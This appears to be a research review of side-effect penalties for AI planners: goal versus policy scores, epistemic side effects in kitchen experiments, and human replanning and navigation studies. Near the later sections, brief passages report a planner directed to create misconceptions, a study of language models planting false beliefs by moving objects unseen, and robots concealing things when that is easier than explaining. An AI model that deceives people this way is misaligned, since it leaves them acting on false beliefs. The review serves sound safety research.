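| What the truck's cleaning leaves open | Goal score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the beaver's planned routes | 1 | 1 |
| The beaver's route to the tree, and a new route for the raccoon | 1 | 2 |

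These two plans get the same goal score because each leaves two of the three goals reachable, so an AI that minimizes the goal score could choose either. The plan that saves both of the beaver's routes does better on the policy score, because the raccoon's new route to the fountain isn't the one it had planned to take.

The policy score may not be right here. Saving both of the beaver's routes leaves the raccoon with no way to reach its fountain. If the raccoon would quickly notice the new route, the other plan is better for it and still leaves the beaver one of its two goals. If the raccoon would never notice, the beaver loses the wood and the raccoon gains nothing. The better choice depends on how well the raccoon replans, which neither score measures.

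### How the software finds the least harmful plan

Klassen and colleagues translate the task into an ordinary planning problem in which some actions carry a penalty, so that existing planning software can solve it. Once the acting agent has reached its goal, the software has to tick off every goal and policy on the list. Each broken one adds its weight to the total penalty, while intact ones add nothing. The solution with the lowest total penalty therefore starts with the plan that does the least damage.

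To check a policy, the software works backwards through the bystander's plan from her goal. For each action, it works out what must be true beforehand for the rest of the plan to succeed. A plan with five actions yields six conditions, one for each action she could start from and one for the goal already being met. Her policy still works if at least one of these conditions holds after the AI has acted, so she can skip steps that the AI has already done. The preliminary report required the whole plan to work from its first action. If someone planned to open a door and the AI had already opened it, her plan would have counted as broken.

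Checking a goal is harder because the software must find a plan itself. It saves the state that the acting agent leaves behind, then lets each agent on the list try to reach its goal, restoring the saved state before the next agent's turn. In effect, the AI's own planner plans for the bystander with complete knowledge of the state, and the score relies on the optimal-planner assumption that she would have found the same plan.

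Assuming optimal planners saves the work of finding out which plans people use, but it didn't reduce computing time. In the ten main problems, planning to protect goals took 14 to 97 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 seconds for protecting policies. The comparison isn't exact because the goal version needed a different planner. Protecting goals was also faster in two enlarged copies of one problem.

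### How many plans broke

Apart from the truck and the animals, the test problems were adapted from three standard domains of the International Planning Competition, as Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues describe in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on painted tiles. In storage, hoists move crates into depots. The researchers made each aircraft, robot or hoist a separate agent.

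Four plans were computed for each problem. The standard plan ignores side effects. A second plan changes as few facts about the world as possible beyond what the goal requires. The policy-preserving plan minimizes the policy score, and the goal-preserving plan minimizes the goal score. All weights were 1. The table omits the two enlarged copies of the third storage problem, which only add irrelevant objects and gave the same counts of broken plans and lost goals.

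| Problem | Plans / goals on the lists | Standard: plans broken | Standard: goals lost | Fewest changes: plans broken | Fewest changes: goals lost | Policy-preserving: plans broken | Goal-preserving: goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 / 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Zenotravel A | 5 / 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Zenotravel B | 4 / 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zenotravel C | 7 / 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
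| Floortile A | 4 / 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile B | 4 / 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile C | 8 / 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Storage A | 6 / 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage B | 4 / 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage C | 7 / 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 52 / 27 | 40 | 6 | 33 | 4 | 11 | 1 |

In seven of the ten problems, the standard plan made none of the other agents' goals unreachable, but it broke 26 of the 34 plans on the lists. Most of this damage was avoidable, since the policy-preserving plans for the same seven problems broke only 6. Over all ten problems, protecting policies reduced the number of broken plans from 40 to 11. Some of those 11 were unavoidable. In Zenotravel C and Storage C, for example, every plan that achieved the acting agent's goal broke at least three.

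Klassen and colleagues didn't publish how many plans the goal-preserving plans broke, in the paper or in the technical appendix. That number would be the most direct measure of what happens when an AI protects only what an ideal planner could still reach. They released their code, so somebody could probably compute it easily.

In the published results, the standard plan made no goals unreachable in seven problems. Its goal score there was 0, the lowest possible, so it was already a goal-preserving plan. An AI penalized only for lost goals could have carried out these seven plans and broken 26 of the 34 familiar plans without penalty. The plans that the goal-preserving software returned may have broken more or fewer than 26, but they must have broken at least 6, because the policy-preserving plans broke 6 and are the best possible by that measure.

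Minimizing changes to the world was a poor substitute for protecting plans, because a single change in the wrong place can matter more than several harmless ones. The plans with the fewest changes still broke 33 of 52 familiar plans. In Floortile A, unrequested changes fell from six to two, yet another agent lost a goal that the standard plan had left reachable.

These numbers aren't estimates of how often an AI would break people's plans in a home or office. The problems are small, and the researchers picked the domains because agents in them can interfere with each other significantly. The listed plans are also part of the test set-up, not records of what people do. Several plans often lead to the same goal, as in Zenotravel A, which has five plans for two goals. Someone who knew two plans for the same goal could switch if one failed, so a broken plan doesn't necessarily mean that the person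 fails.

A plan that isn't on the list gets no protection. Klassen and colleagues warn that an AI trying to preserve the goals on its list could disrupt the environment further and make other goals unreachable. Klassen and McIlraith suggest learning from experience which goals and plans are likely. They argue that many goals recur. For example, a library visitor will probably want to check out a book.

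### People can replan

People don't give up as soon as their usual plan fails. If a robot leaves a box in the corridor, most people walk round it. But in the experiments, each policy comes from a single sequence of actions and specifies nothing outside it, so an agent whose plan no longer works just stops. The policy score therefore understates what people can do, while the goal score overstates it.

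The definition of a policy side effect doesn't require such rigid agents. A policy can be any rule for choosing actions, including "if the door is locked, try the next one". If a policy included a person's usual ways of coping, it would count as broken only when those failed too. But a designer would then have to know how the person copes as well as which route they normally take.

A simple formula shows what the two scores leave out. Suppose that a person's plan has failed and that another way to her goal exists. She finds it with probability $q$, it is worth $V_{\text{new}}$ to her, and looking for it costs her $c$ in time and effort whether or not she succeeds. Then what she can expect after the AI has acted is

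$$q\,V_{\text{new}} - c$$

The goal score treats $q$ as 1 and $c$ as 0, and leaves out how much worse the new way may be. The policy score treats $q$ as 0.

Either assumption can lead an AI to the more harmful action. Suppose a robot can rearrange an office by moving either the printers or the medical supplies, and everyone could still get what they need in both cases. Finding the moved items is worth 1 to each person who needs them. Moving the printers breaks the routines of ten people, who each have a 95% chance of finding them and lose 0.05 by searching. Each person is 0.1 worse off on average, for a total loss of 1. Moving the medical supplies breaks the routines of two people, who each have a 10% chance of finding them and lose 0.2 by searching. Each person is 1.1 worse off on average, for a total loss of 2.2. The goal score is 0 for both actions, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer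 either. The policy score is 10 for the printers and 2 for the supplies, so a robot that minimizes it moves the supplies.

The policy score can even lead an AI to make a goal permanently unreachable. Suppose that one action breaks two familiar routes to a library but leaves an obvious detour, and that another closes the only route to a pharmacy. With equal weights, the policy score is 2 for the first action and 1 for the second, so the AI closes the route to the pharmacy. With the goal score, it would break the library routes instead. A designer who knows some of people's plans could therefore penalize lost goals heavily and use broken plans to choose between actions that leave all goals reachable. With this combined score, the AI would have chosen the beaver's two routes in the wildlife example and prevented at least some of the damage in the seven problems, but it would still make the wrong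 choice about the medical supplies.

### The missing cost of replanning

Klassen and McIlraith give two reasons for protecting a plan even when its goal stays reachable. The first is that it saves the other agent the effort of replanning. The policy score doesn't measure that effort, so a plan that takes a moment to replace counts as much as one that takes a week. The second is that the other agent may not know its plan no longer works. Accounting for such hidden changes requires a model of what people know.

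In their poster, Klassen and colleagues list side effects on other agents' plan costs as future work. If they mean the cost of the best remaining plan, that measure would include the extra length of a detour but, like discounting, leave out the effort of finding it.

Later planning research has measured similar quantities, but not for bystanders. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner trade the cost of its actions against the number of facts it changes. In one example, a delivery truck has two plans of equal cost, and one of them returns the truck to its starting point, where it may be useful for the next job. Counting changed facts may be a poor guide to whose plans have failed, as in the experiments by Klassen and colleagues. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) does measure how much an action adds to the cost of later tasks. A robot sorting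 blocks by colour puts a white block in the blue region, where it is in the way of the next task, and then needs an extra step to move it. A robot that anticipates later tasks puts the block in the white region straight away. But in that work the robot deals with its own side effects, and it doesn't have to discover what has changed.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, puts an explicit price on replanning. The theory is about an AI agent whose own plan has broken, though much of it would apply to a bystander. The agent can repair the old plan, make a new one, or give up and take whatever else is available. The value of making a new plan is

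$$U_{\text{replan}} = V - c_P - \sigma D$$

where $V$ is the value of the best plan that is still possible, $c_P$ is the cost of working out a new plan, $D$ is the number of actions that differ from the old one, and $\sigma$ is the cost of each difference, because other people have made arrangements that depend on the old plan.

The option of giving up matters for side-effect penalties because a person can reasonably abandon a goal she could still reach. Suppose a trip to the market is worth 10 to her and a robot has blocked the lane she uses. Another route is just as good, but the effort of working it out would subtract 4 from the trip's value, and rearranging the lift she promised a neighbour and her lunch plans afterwards would subtract another 7. The trip would now be worth −1, so she stays at home. She has lost the full 10, although she isn't a poor planner and the goal score is still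 0.

Tewari also derives that if one random action fails in a plan of $n$ actions, the expected number of actions that need rechecking is $1 + R/n$, where $R$ is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. This is 1 for ten independent errands and 5.5 for ten steps in strict order. The formula gives an upper limit on the actual damage, since a good substitute for the failed action can leave the later steps intact. An AI that knew a bystander's plan could use the formula to tell which failures are likely to disrupt much of her plan, whereas the policy score counts all broken plans the same.

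Even a small disruption can leave a plan hard to repair. Tewari cites a proof by Nebel and Koehler that adapting an existing plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. Planning from scratch also tends to produce an unfamiliar plan. Tewari also reports one set of tests by Fox and colleagues in which repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66%. The plan an ideal planner would choose after the AI has acted may therefore have little in common with the one a person knows.

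If planning software becomes cheap enough, $c_P$ may fall close to zero, and Tewari shows that the only reason left to keep an old plan would then be that others depend on it. A good digital assistant would spare a bystander much of the work of finding a new route, but she would still have to rearrange the lift and the lunch. Tewari checked the results numerically against the model, not against people's behaviour, and leaves the choice of $\sigma$ to the designer.

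Navigation experiments measure how people and animals cope with a blocked route. In *Backtracking during navigation is correlated with enhanced anterior cingulate activity*, the terrain changed while people were on their way to a target. The researchers recorded whether people took the best remaining path and, if not, how many extra steps they took. People took more steps off the best route after detours than after most other changes. Relative to the length of the best remaining route, however, they strayed furthest when a shortcut opened up, so people can be slow to benefit from improvements too. In *A New Paradigm for the Study of Cognitive Flexibility*, children and adolescents learned a path through a maze, and the researchers then blocked that path. The participants often set off in the old direction first, though many started along a new path immediately.

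Settling on a new routine can take much longer than getting past the obstacle once. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, researchers blocked the best route through a maze for 14 mice. The mice needed 10.4 days on average before they took the same detour in more than 75% of trials on two consecutive days, and 11 of them settled on a route other than the second-shortest. *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps* tested a simulated animal whose internal map was out of date after a new wall appeared. In 9 of 64 runs, it didn't get back to its goal within the trial limit. These figures can't be applied to a person in an office, but similar measurements would show how often people find another way, how much worse it is, and how long they spend looking, which are the quantities required for the formula.

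## What is lost when people do not know what the AI changed?

A person looks for a new plan only after she notices that the old one has failed. If somebody eats the cake she left in the fridge, she may not find out until after dinner, when the shops have closed. Had she known in the afternoon, she could have bought another. Klassen and colleagues use the cake example in *Epistemic Side Effects*, where they define an epistemic side effect as an unrequested change in what someone knows or believes. Her belief about the cake stays the same but becomes false, which they count as a change in her knowledge because only true beliefs can be knowledge.

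Some epistemic side effects leave a person ignorant rather than mistaken, as when a robot moves her things and she doesn't know where they are. Even a true belief can lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a virtual assistant truthfully tells Bob that the mall is open, and he goes there during a pandemic and gets infected. Klassen and colleagues argue that epistemic side effects may be harder to avoid than physical ones because beliefs, unlike a broken vase, are largely unobservable.

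### Scoring what she has seen as well as the state

In the model, the robot observes the whole state of the environment and acts first. The human acts afterwards and observes only part of the state. How well she can expect to do depends on both her history $h$, which determines what she will do, and the state $s$, which determines what happens when she does it. The history-state value $V^{\pi}(h,s)$ is the total reward she can expect if she follows policy $\pi$ from that history and state.

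The robot receives its ordinary reward, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$, until its last step. On that step it receives

$$r' = \alpha_1\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h, s_{t+1})\big]$$

This is the bonus from *Be Considerate* with the history added. The probabilities $P$ and caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ are the same. The robot can now earn different rewards for two runs that end in the same state. If it moves the utensils while she watches, she goes straight to them later, so the robot earns more than if it moves them while she is out.

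Klassen and colleagues also describe a version that gives the robot no credit for making the human better off than she was at the start. They cap the average over her possible value functions, whereas *Be Considerate* capped each value function separately. The difference matters when people want different things. Suppose a move would save five steps for someone who wants dishes and add five steps for someone who wants utensils, and the human is equally likely to want either. The average doesn't change, so the robot is not penalized under the newer cap, but it would be under the older one.

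### Five experiments in one kitchen

The run in which the human lost a step looking for the utensils is experiment B, one of five in the same small kitchen. In A to C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one, and she looks for her item in its original place first. She loses one point for every action. The table below shows the extra points she loses because of what the robot did.

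| How the robot models the human | A: wants dishes | B: wants utensils | C: wants dishes, checks one cupboard | D: wet floor | E: expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (no penalty term) | −7 | 0 | task impossible | −10 | −8 |
| As if she observed everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| With her partial observability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot without a penalty term puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the human has full observability puts everything in the right cupboard, which is closer for her. The third robot, which uses the method of Klassen and colleagues, takes four extra steps to return each item to its original place.

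The full-observability robot did well in experiments A and C partly by luck, since the dishes had been in the right cupboard all along. It moved the thing the human wanted only in experiment B.

The third robot's decision to put things back was a close one, although its row of zeros doesn't show this. The robot considered the human equally likely to want dishes or utensils, so leaving everything in the right cupboard would have added half a step to her task on average. The experiments set $\alpha_2$ to 4.01, so the robot counted that half step as about two of its own. It would therefore take two extra steps to prevent the delay, but not three.

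The human couldn't see the robot's actions in any of these experiments, so her history was always empty when the robot finished. The improvement came from modelling a person who can't see through cupboard doors and expects things to be where they were before. Nobody tested whether the robot would use the history well, for example by moving things while she was watching.

### Why an all-knowing person needs no warning signs

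In experiment D, the human can't see that the floor is wet, but she can see a "Wet Floor" sign in the middle of the kitchen. If the robot drives over the sign and knocks it down, she slips and loses ten points. The third robot takes a path two steps longer and leaves the sign standing. The full-observability robot knocks it over because in its model she can already see the wet floor and doesn't need the sign.

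For the same reason, the AI at the clinic had no incentive to post the door code. Its penalty also would not discourage it from removing existing labels, notices and maps. For example, it could paint over the arrows to the emergency exit without increasing its penalty.

In experiment E, the human only needs something from the fridge. The right cupboard contains expired food, and the robot must decide whether to use a step to close the cupboard door. If it leaves the door open, she sees the food but can't tell that it has expired. She loses three points for the time she spends eating it and five more for getting sick. Only the third robot closes the door. The full-observability robot assumes that she would know the food had expired and leave it alone.

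Over the five experiments, the human lost 19 points because of the full-observability robot, 1 from the misplaced utensils and 18 from the two hazards. The researchers chose how many points to deduct for a fall or an illness, so we can't apply this ratio to real kitchens. But in D and E the robot did exactly as much harm as the robot without a penalty term, so its side-effect penalty gave her no protection from the hazards she needed information to avoid.

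The closed cupboard in E is a slightly uncomfortable success, because the robot protects the human by hiding food from her. The food is still there, and she may open the cupboard tomorrow. The model ends when she leaves the kitchen, so the robot gains nothing from making sure she knows about the food. More generally, a robot that is rewarded only for how well she does will conceal things whenever that is easier than explaining them.

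### If she checks only one cupboard

In experiment C, the human gives up if her item isn't in the first cupboard she tries. She wanted the dishes, which the full-observability robot had left in place. Klassen and colleagues didn't test what would happen if she wanted the utensils instead, but the result follows from where each robot puts things. The robot without a penalty term and the third robot both leave the utensils in the corner cupboard, where she would find them. The full-observability robot moves them to the right cupboard. She would open the corner cupboard, see that they were gone and leave, so her task would be impossible.

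The flatmate's optimal value has risen while her behavioural value has fallen, as happened when the robot moved the flour closer to her, but this time her behavioural value has fallen as far as it can. If she searched as sensibly as her limited view allows, she would lose only one step, as in B. She loses the rest because she gives up after one cupboard. A designer who stopped assuming that she sees everything, but still assumed that she plans perfectly with what she sees, would therefore miss most of the harm.

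The third robot was also wrong about the human in C, since it expected her to try the second cupboard. Its mistake did no harm because returning an item to its old place works however she searches. But if putting things back had taken three steps more than using the right cupboard, the robot would have used the right cupboard, expecting her to lose half a step on average. The person who wants the utensils and checks only one cupboard would then have failed, even though the penalty took her partial observability into account.

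Experiments on human search would have to establish how many real people give up that soon. Klassen and colleagues tested their handwritten human policies in only one kitchen, where chance never affects an action's outcome. They suggest that a robot might eventually learn the distribution of value functions with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from what they do.

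### Putting beliefs into the model

The human's beliefs affect the formula's value only through her policy. Klassen and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to represent tasks whose purpose is to learn something, such as where an object is, and prevents the designer from penalizing a false belief directly. A robot could leave someone with a dozen false beliefs about her kitchen and receive no penalty, as long as none of them made her worse off during the one visit in the model.

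In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith represent beliefs explicitly. A designer can tell their planner to move an object to the kitchen and, if possible, to leave the others knowing where it is. In one test problem, an agent walks along a corridor and announces a secret, which anyone nearby believes. With seven other agents, a plan that only had to reach the goal took five actions. When the planner was also asked to give everyone a correct belief about the secret, the plan took eight actions and gave five of the seven a correct belief. Planning time rose from about 4 to 15 seconds.

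A penalty for false beliefs would cover the moved utensils and the fallen sign. It might not cover the expired food, because the human correctly believes there is food in the cupboard. To cover that case, the designer would have to list "the food is safe to eat" among the facts the human should be right about.

Explicit models of belief can also reintroduce the assumption of an ideal reasoner. In classical epistemic logic, a person believes everything that follows from her beliefs. If she reads a notice in the hall that workmen will remove the corner cupboard on Monday, she knows at once that the utensils will be somewhere else. A real flatmate may read the notice and still walk to the corner on Monday. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues list this problem as an open challenge, since people fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget.

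An AI that can predict beliefs well enough to keep them accurate can also use those predictions to mislead. When the researchers had the planner aim for misconceptions in the corridor problem, it misled four of the seven agents. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) studies whether language models can produce chosen beliefs in others by acting on the world. In one practice puzzle, the solution is to send Olivia to the cafeteria and move a laptop while she is away, so that she doesn't know it has moved. This deliberately creates the kind of gap in knowledge that the full-observability robot in B created by mistake.

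Later work on side effects hasn't always kept partial observability. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to value functions that depend only on the state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a side-effect penalty with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. But the person in its grid experiments is trapped in a water vat and needs rescuing, so the experiments don't involve false beliefs. Most of the relevant progress comes from research on robots that work with people.

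### Putting things back or telling people

An AI that has changed something can put it back the way people expect, or tell them about the change. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, studied a similar choice for a robot with a human supervisor. The robot can act as she expects, or do something else and explain why. Their planner balances the two.

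Restoring costs the person nothing, and she doesn't have to read, believe or remember anything. Telling her works less reliably. Suppose she would lose $L$ if she didn't know about a change and nothing if she did. Reading a message costs her $i$, and with probability $m$ she reads it in time and remembers it. Her expected loss is then

$$i + (1-m)\,L$$

In experiment D, $L$ is 10. If the robot knocked the sign over and left a note that worked nine times in ten, and she lost one point by reading it, she would still lose two points on average in total. The robot can avoid this by taking two extra steps around the sign. If the robot put a spoon in the wrong drawer, reading a note about it may be more trouble for her than searching for the spoon.

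But some changes can't be undone, such as eating a cake, and others are the purpose of the task, such as changing a password after a break-in. Telling people is then the only remedy. Telling people is also better when the change is an improvement. The right cupboard is closer, so a flatmate who knew the utensils were there would save steps on every visit. If the robot always put them back, she would keep taking the longer walk. And restoring the previous state helps only those who knew what it was. If another flatmate moved the salt yesterday, returning it to yesterday's place leaves everyone else searching.

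A robot can also wait and make the change in front of the person. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) presents a planner that considers this option. A human and a robot sort cubes into two boxes, and cubes from different tables must end up in different boxes. While the human fetches a cube from the other table, the robot may keep working. If the boxes are transparent, she sees what it has done when she returns. If they are opaque, the robot can tell her, wait for her to ask, or keep one cube back and put it in the right box while she watches.

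To choose among these, the planner must track everything she might think the robot did while she was away, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of unseen actions. With three cubes and opaque boxes, planning took about 16 minutes when the robot could take two actions in her absence and three and a half hours when it could take four. Shekhar and colleagues hadn't yet completed a user study of this planner. The human in their setup is also a partner in the task, so she knows that the robot has been working and has a reason to ask, but a bystander may not know this or have a reason to ask.

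Telling people about every change would soon annoy them. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, note that too much or too little communication can disturb a task, so their robot speaks only when a false belief would affect the outcome. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) let the user start the conversation. She can ask their wheelchair-mounted robot arm, for example, why it can't grasp the greenish cup, and correct it if it is wrong. Besch and colleagues consider it unrealistic for the robot to know everything she believes, and this approach doesn't require it. But someone who doesn't suspect that anything has changed won't ask, and the human in experiment D has no reason to ask about a floor that she believes is dry.

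Current methods are unreliable if the robot has to decide for itself when to step in. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes. In one scenario, David looks for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot should fetch it from the fridge once his mistake holds him up. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, intervened in time in 10.6% of the episodes where someone needed help and completed 3.8% of the tasks. It correctly stayed out of the way in 99.5% of the episodes where nobody needed help, but a robot that never does anything would score 100% on that measure. The paper's own system, which keeps a table of where each person believes things are, intervened in time in 35.7% of cases and completed 14.4% of the tasks. It completed no tasks when the table was removed.

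An AI that caused the change has an easier job than the robots in *MindHelper*, because it knows what it moved and only has to work out who doesn't know. But it would need a different rule for when to speak. Zhang and colleagues want the robot to stay silent until a false belief blocks the person's task. That is reasonable for a missing apple, but a person who doesn't know the floor is wet has no trouble until they fall, so the AI would need to warn them before then.

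## How do real people find, use and lose their options?

When an AI blocks someone's usual route, her loss depends on whether she finds another way, how good that way is, and how much trouble she has looking for it. Psychologists and economists have measured some of this in real people. Their results can replace a few of the invented numbers in examples like the moved printers, though none of them tested an AI or a side-effect penalty.

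### Where people stop looking

The planning gap is easiest to measure in a task small enough for a computer to work out the best plan. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a network of six boxes on a screen. Pressing one of two keys moved them from each box to one of two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. They had to earn as much as they could in two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many for most people to go through in their heads.

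Some moves brought a large loss but often led to a gain of 140. For one group the loss was also 140, and an equally good sequence of moves that avoided it was always available, so people could refuse to think beyond the loss without earning less. For the other two groups the loss was 100 or 70, and people who refused to think beyond it often earned less. People stopped searching at large losses no less often when doing so reduced their earnings. In the statistical model that fitted best, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than after other moves. That model predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 77% for a model in which people examine every sequence to the end.

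The volunteers weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains. Huys and colleagues allowed for this dislike of losing and still found evidence that the volunteers stopped searching. The effect also appeared when the loss came later in a run of moves. Where the loss was small enough to be worth taking, volunteers accepted it in a run of three moves but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a run of five.

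People can stop thinking through a plan when they reach an unpleasant step, even if they know all the steps that follow. Suppose an AI closes a free car park, and the nearest alternative takes a £20 deposit at the gate and refunds it at the exit. An ideal planner would count the refund and park there at no cost, but someone who stops planning at the deposit drives home.

The volunteers also made a mistake like looking in the old cupboard. In one box, pressing a key that lost 20 was worthwhile if they had moves left, because it took them to a second box that led to the large gain. On the last move, that key only lost them 20, while the other key gained 20. The screen showed the number of moves, but the volunteers still pressed the losing key on about 40% of these trials. Huys and colleagues attribute this to an attraction the second box had acquired through earlier rewards. If old habits work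 the same way at home, telling a flatmate that the flour has moved won't always stop her from going to the old cupboard.

People differed in how often they broke off. Those who reported more symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop at large losses, even though the researchers had screened out anyone with a psychiatric disorder. The volunteers came from a university subject pool and averaged about 24 years old, so the general population may vary more.

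### Simplified maps

People also make planning easier by leaving things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe how someone with limited attention should do this. In their mazes every step costs one point. Let $c$ be the set of obstacles that a person takes into account and $\pi_c$ the best plan if no other obstacles existed. The value of her simplification is

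$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is what the plan earns in the real maze and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles she has to think about. Leaving out an obstacle saves a point of effort, but if it turns out to be in her way, she pays for it in steps.

The formula limits how large her planning gap can be. Someone who took all $N$ obstacles into account would score $V^* - N$. The best simplification, $c^*$, has to score at least as much, so

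$$V^* - U(\pi_{c^*}) \le N - |c^*|$$

If she thinks about only three of seven obstacles, and they are the right three, she takes at most four more steps than necessary. Ignoring the others is then a sensible way to save effort, and Ho and colleagues see it that way too.

Their participants' behaviour roughly matched the formula. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the ones the model picked out. In later mazes, the researchers placed some relevant obstacles far from the best path, and people remembered those too. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for two comparison groups that didn't plan. One looked at the same pictures for the same length of time, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along somebody else's path. In another version, people had to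 uncover obstacles with the mouse before moving, and they mostly uncovered the ones that mattered.

These results support assuming optimal planners, at least where everything is in plain sight. But the participants got a new maze every time, so they had to look at each one afresh, which people don't usually do in their own kitchens. The limit on the gap holds only if a person's simplification suits the current layout. If a robot moves an object she has learned to ignore into her path, she may still plan with the old layout in mind, in which case the formula no longer limits her loss.

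Pedestrians seem to simplify in another way. *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed 552,478 walks that a phone app recorded in Boston and San Francisco. The 14,380 walkers consistently took longer routes than necessary. The extra distance, as a share of the shortest route, grew with the distance to the destination but mostly levelled off for destinations more than about a kilometre away.

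The researchers compared two explanations. In the first, people try to minimise distance but misjudge how long each street is. In the second, they prefer streets that point towards the destination, so each street is scored by multiplying its length by its angle from the straight line to the destination, and a lower score is better. One walker took a 938-metre route when a 935-metre route was available. Her route scored 400 and the shorter one scored 516, so a preference for direction explains her choice. The direction model fitted better for 68% of walks between points 150 metres apart, but for only 53% at one kilometre.

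A long route isn't necessarily a planning failure. Bongiorno and colleagues didn't know who the walkers were, how well they knew the area or why they were walking. Someone who takes a longer route past the park because she likes trees hasn't planned badly if seeing the trees is part of her goal. However, people also tended to take different routes in the two directions between the same places, which neither a preference for short routes nor misjudged distances would explain. Hills and sunlight might explain some of this asymmetry, but a pleasant street is usually about as pleasant on the way back. The asymmetry is therefore better evidence of a mental shortcut than the extra distance is.

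The walker in the example also shows that a person can deviate from the best plan and lose almost nothing. If a robot blocked her usual street, she could take the other one and save three metres. An AI designed to avoid surprising her has to know which street she uses, but an AI designed only to avoid lengthening her walk can safely treat her as an ideal planner here.

### A strike that improved some journeys

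Londoners plan Underground trips with a map that shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to ride between them.

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. Every station was open again on 7 February, so commuters could return to their old routes. Some didn't, which suggests that they had found better ones.

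The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in behaviour among commuters whom the strike had pushed off their usual journey with the change among everyone else. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the weather. Identifying the disrupted commuters was difficult because the cards record where people enter and leave the network but not where they change trains.

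Commuters who departed from their usual journey during the strike became 5.7 percentage points less likely than other commuters to make that journey afterwards. For commuters whose usual station had closed, the difference was only 0.9 points. Larcom and colleagues prefer the larger figure because the second group leaves out affected commuters who were cut off by a closed connecting station. But the first group includes people who were changing their journeys anyway, for example because they had just started a new job. The true effect is probably somewhere in between. Among 6,946 people who had made exactly the same trip every morning before the strike, the corresponding differences in the share who had switched by the end were 5.4 and 2.6 points.

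Commuters who had departed from their usual journeys during the strike saved about 20 seconds per trip afterwards, compared with other commuters, on an average trip of 32 minutes. This averages the few who found a better route with the many who didn't. During the strike they had lost 4.5 minutes per trip, or 18 minutes over two days of return trips. At 40 seconds a day, the group would make up the lost time in 27 working days, but the records stop six working days after the strike, so nobody knows whether the savings lasted that long.

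Missing information seems to explain part of the planning gap. People changed their journeys more where the map was more distorted and, on weaker evidence, where lines were slow. The commuters could have tried other routes at any time, and Larcom and colleagues argue that the trouble of doing so was too small to justify never trying. They value saving 40 seconds a day for four years at about £380, far more than most people would need to be paid to try another route for one day. That sum depends on an estimate from other research of how commuting affects life satisfaction, and on the savings lasting. In the journal version, they say more cautiously that search costs "alone are unlikely to explain" the behaviour.

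After the strike, the commuters' optimal value was the same as before, since the same trains were running again. The behavioural value of those who had found a better route rose, so their planning gap shrank. A temporary closure can therefore do some people good. But the study includes only people who travelled on at least one of the strike days, so it misses anyone who stayed at home on both days because they couldn't find a way to work. It therefore provides some evidence about how good the new routes were, but very little about how many people failed to find one.

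### Practice at planning

The commuters had plenty of practice at one route, but practice at planning itself works differently. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 12 quadrillion positions, so nobody can search them all.

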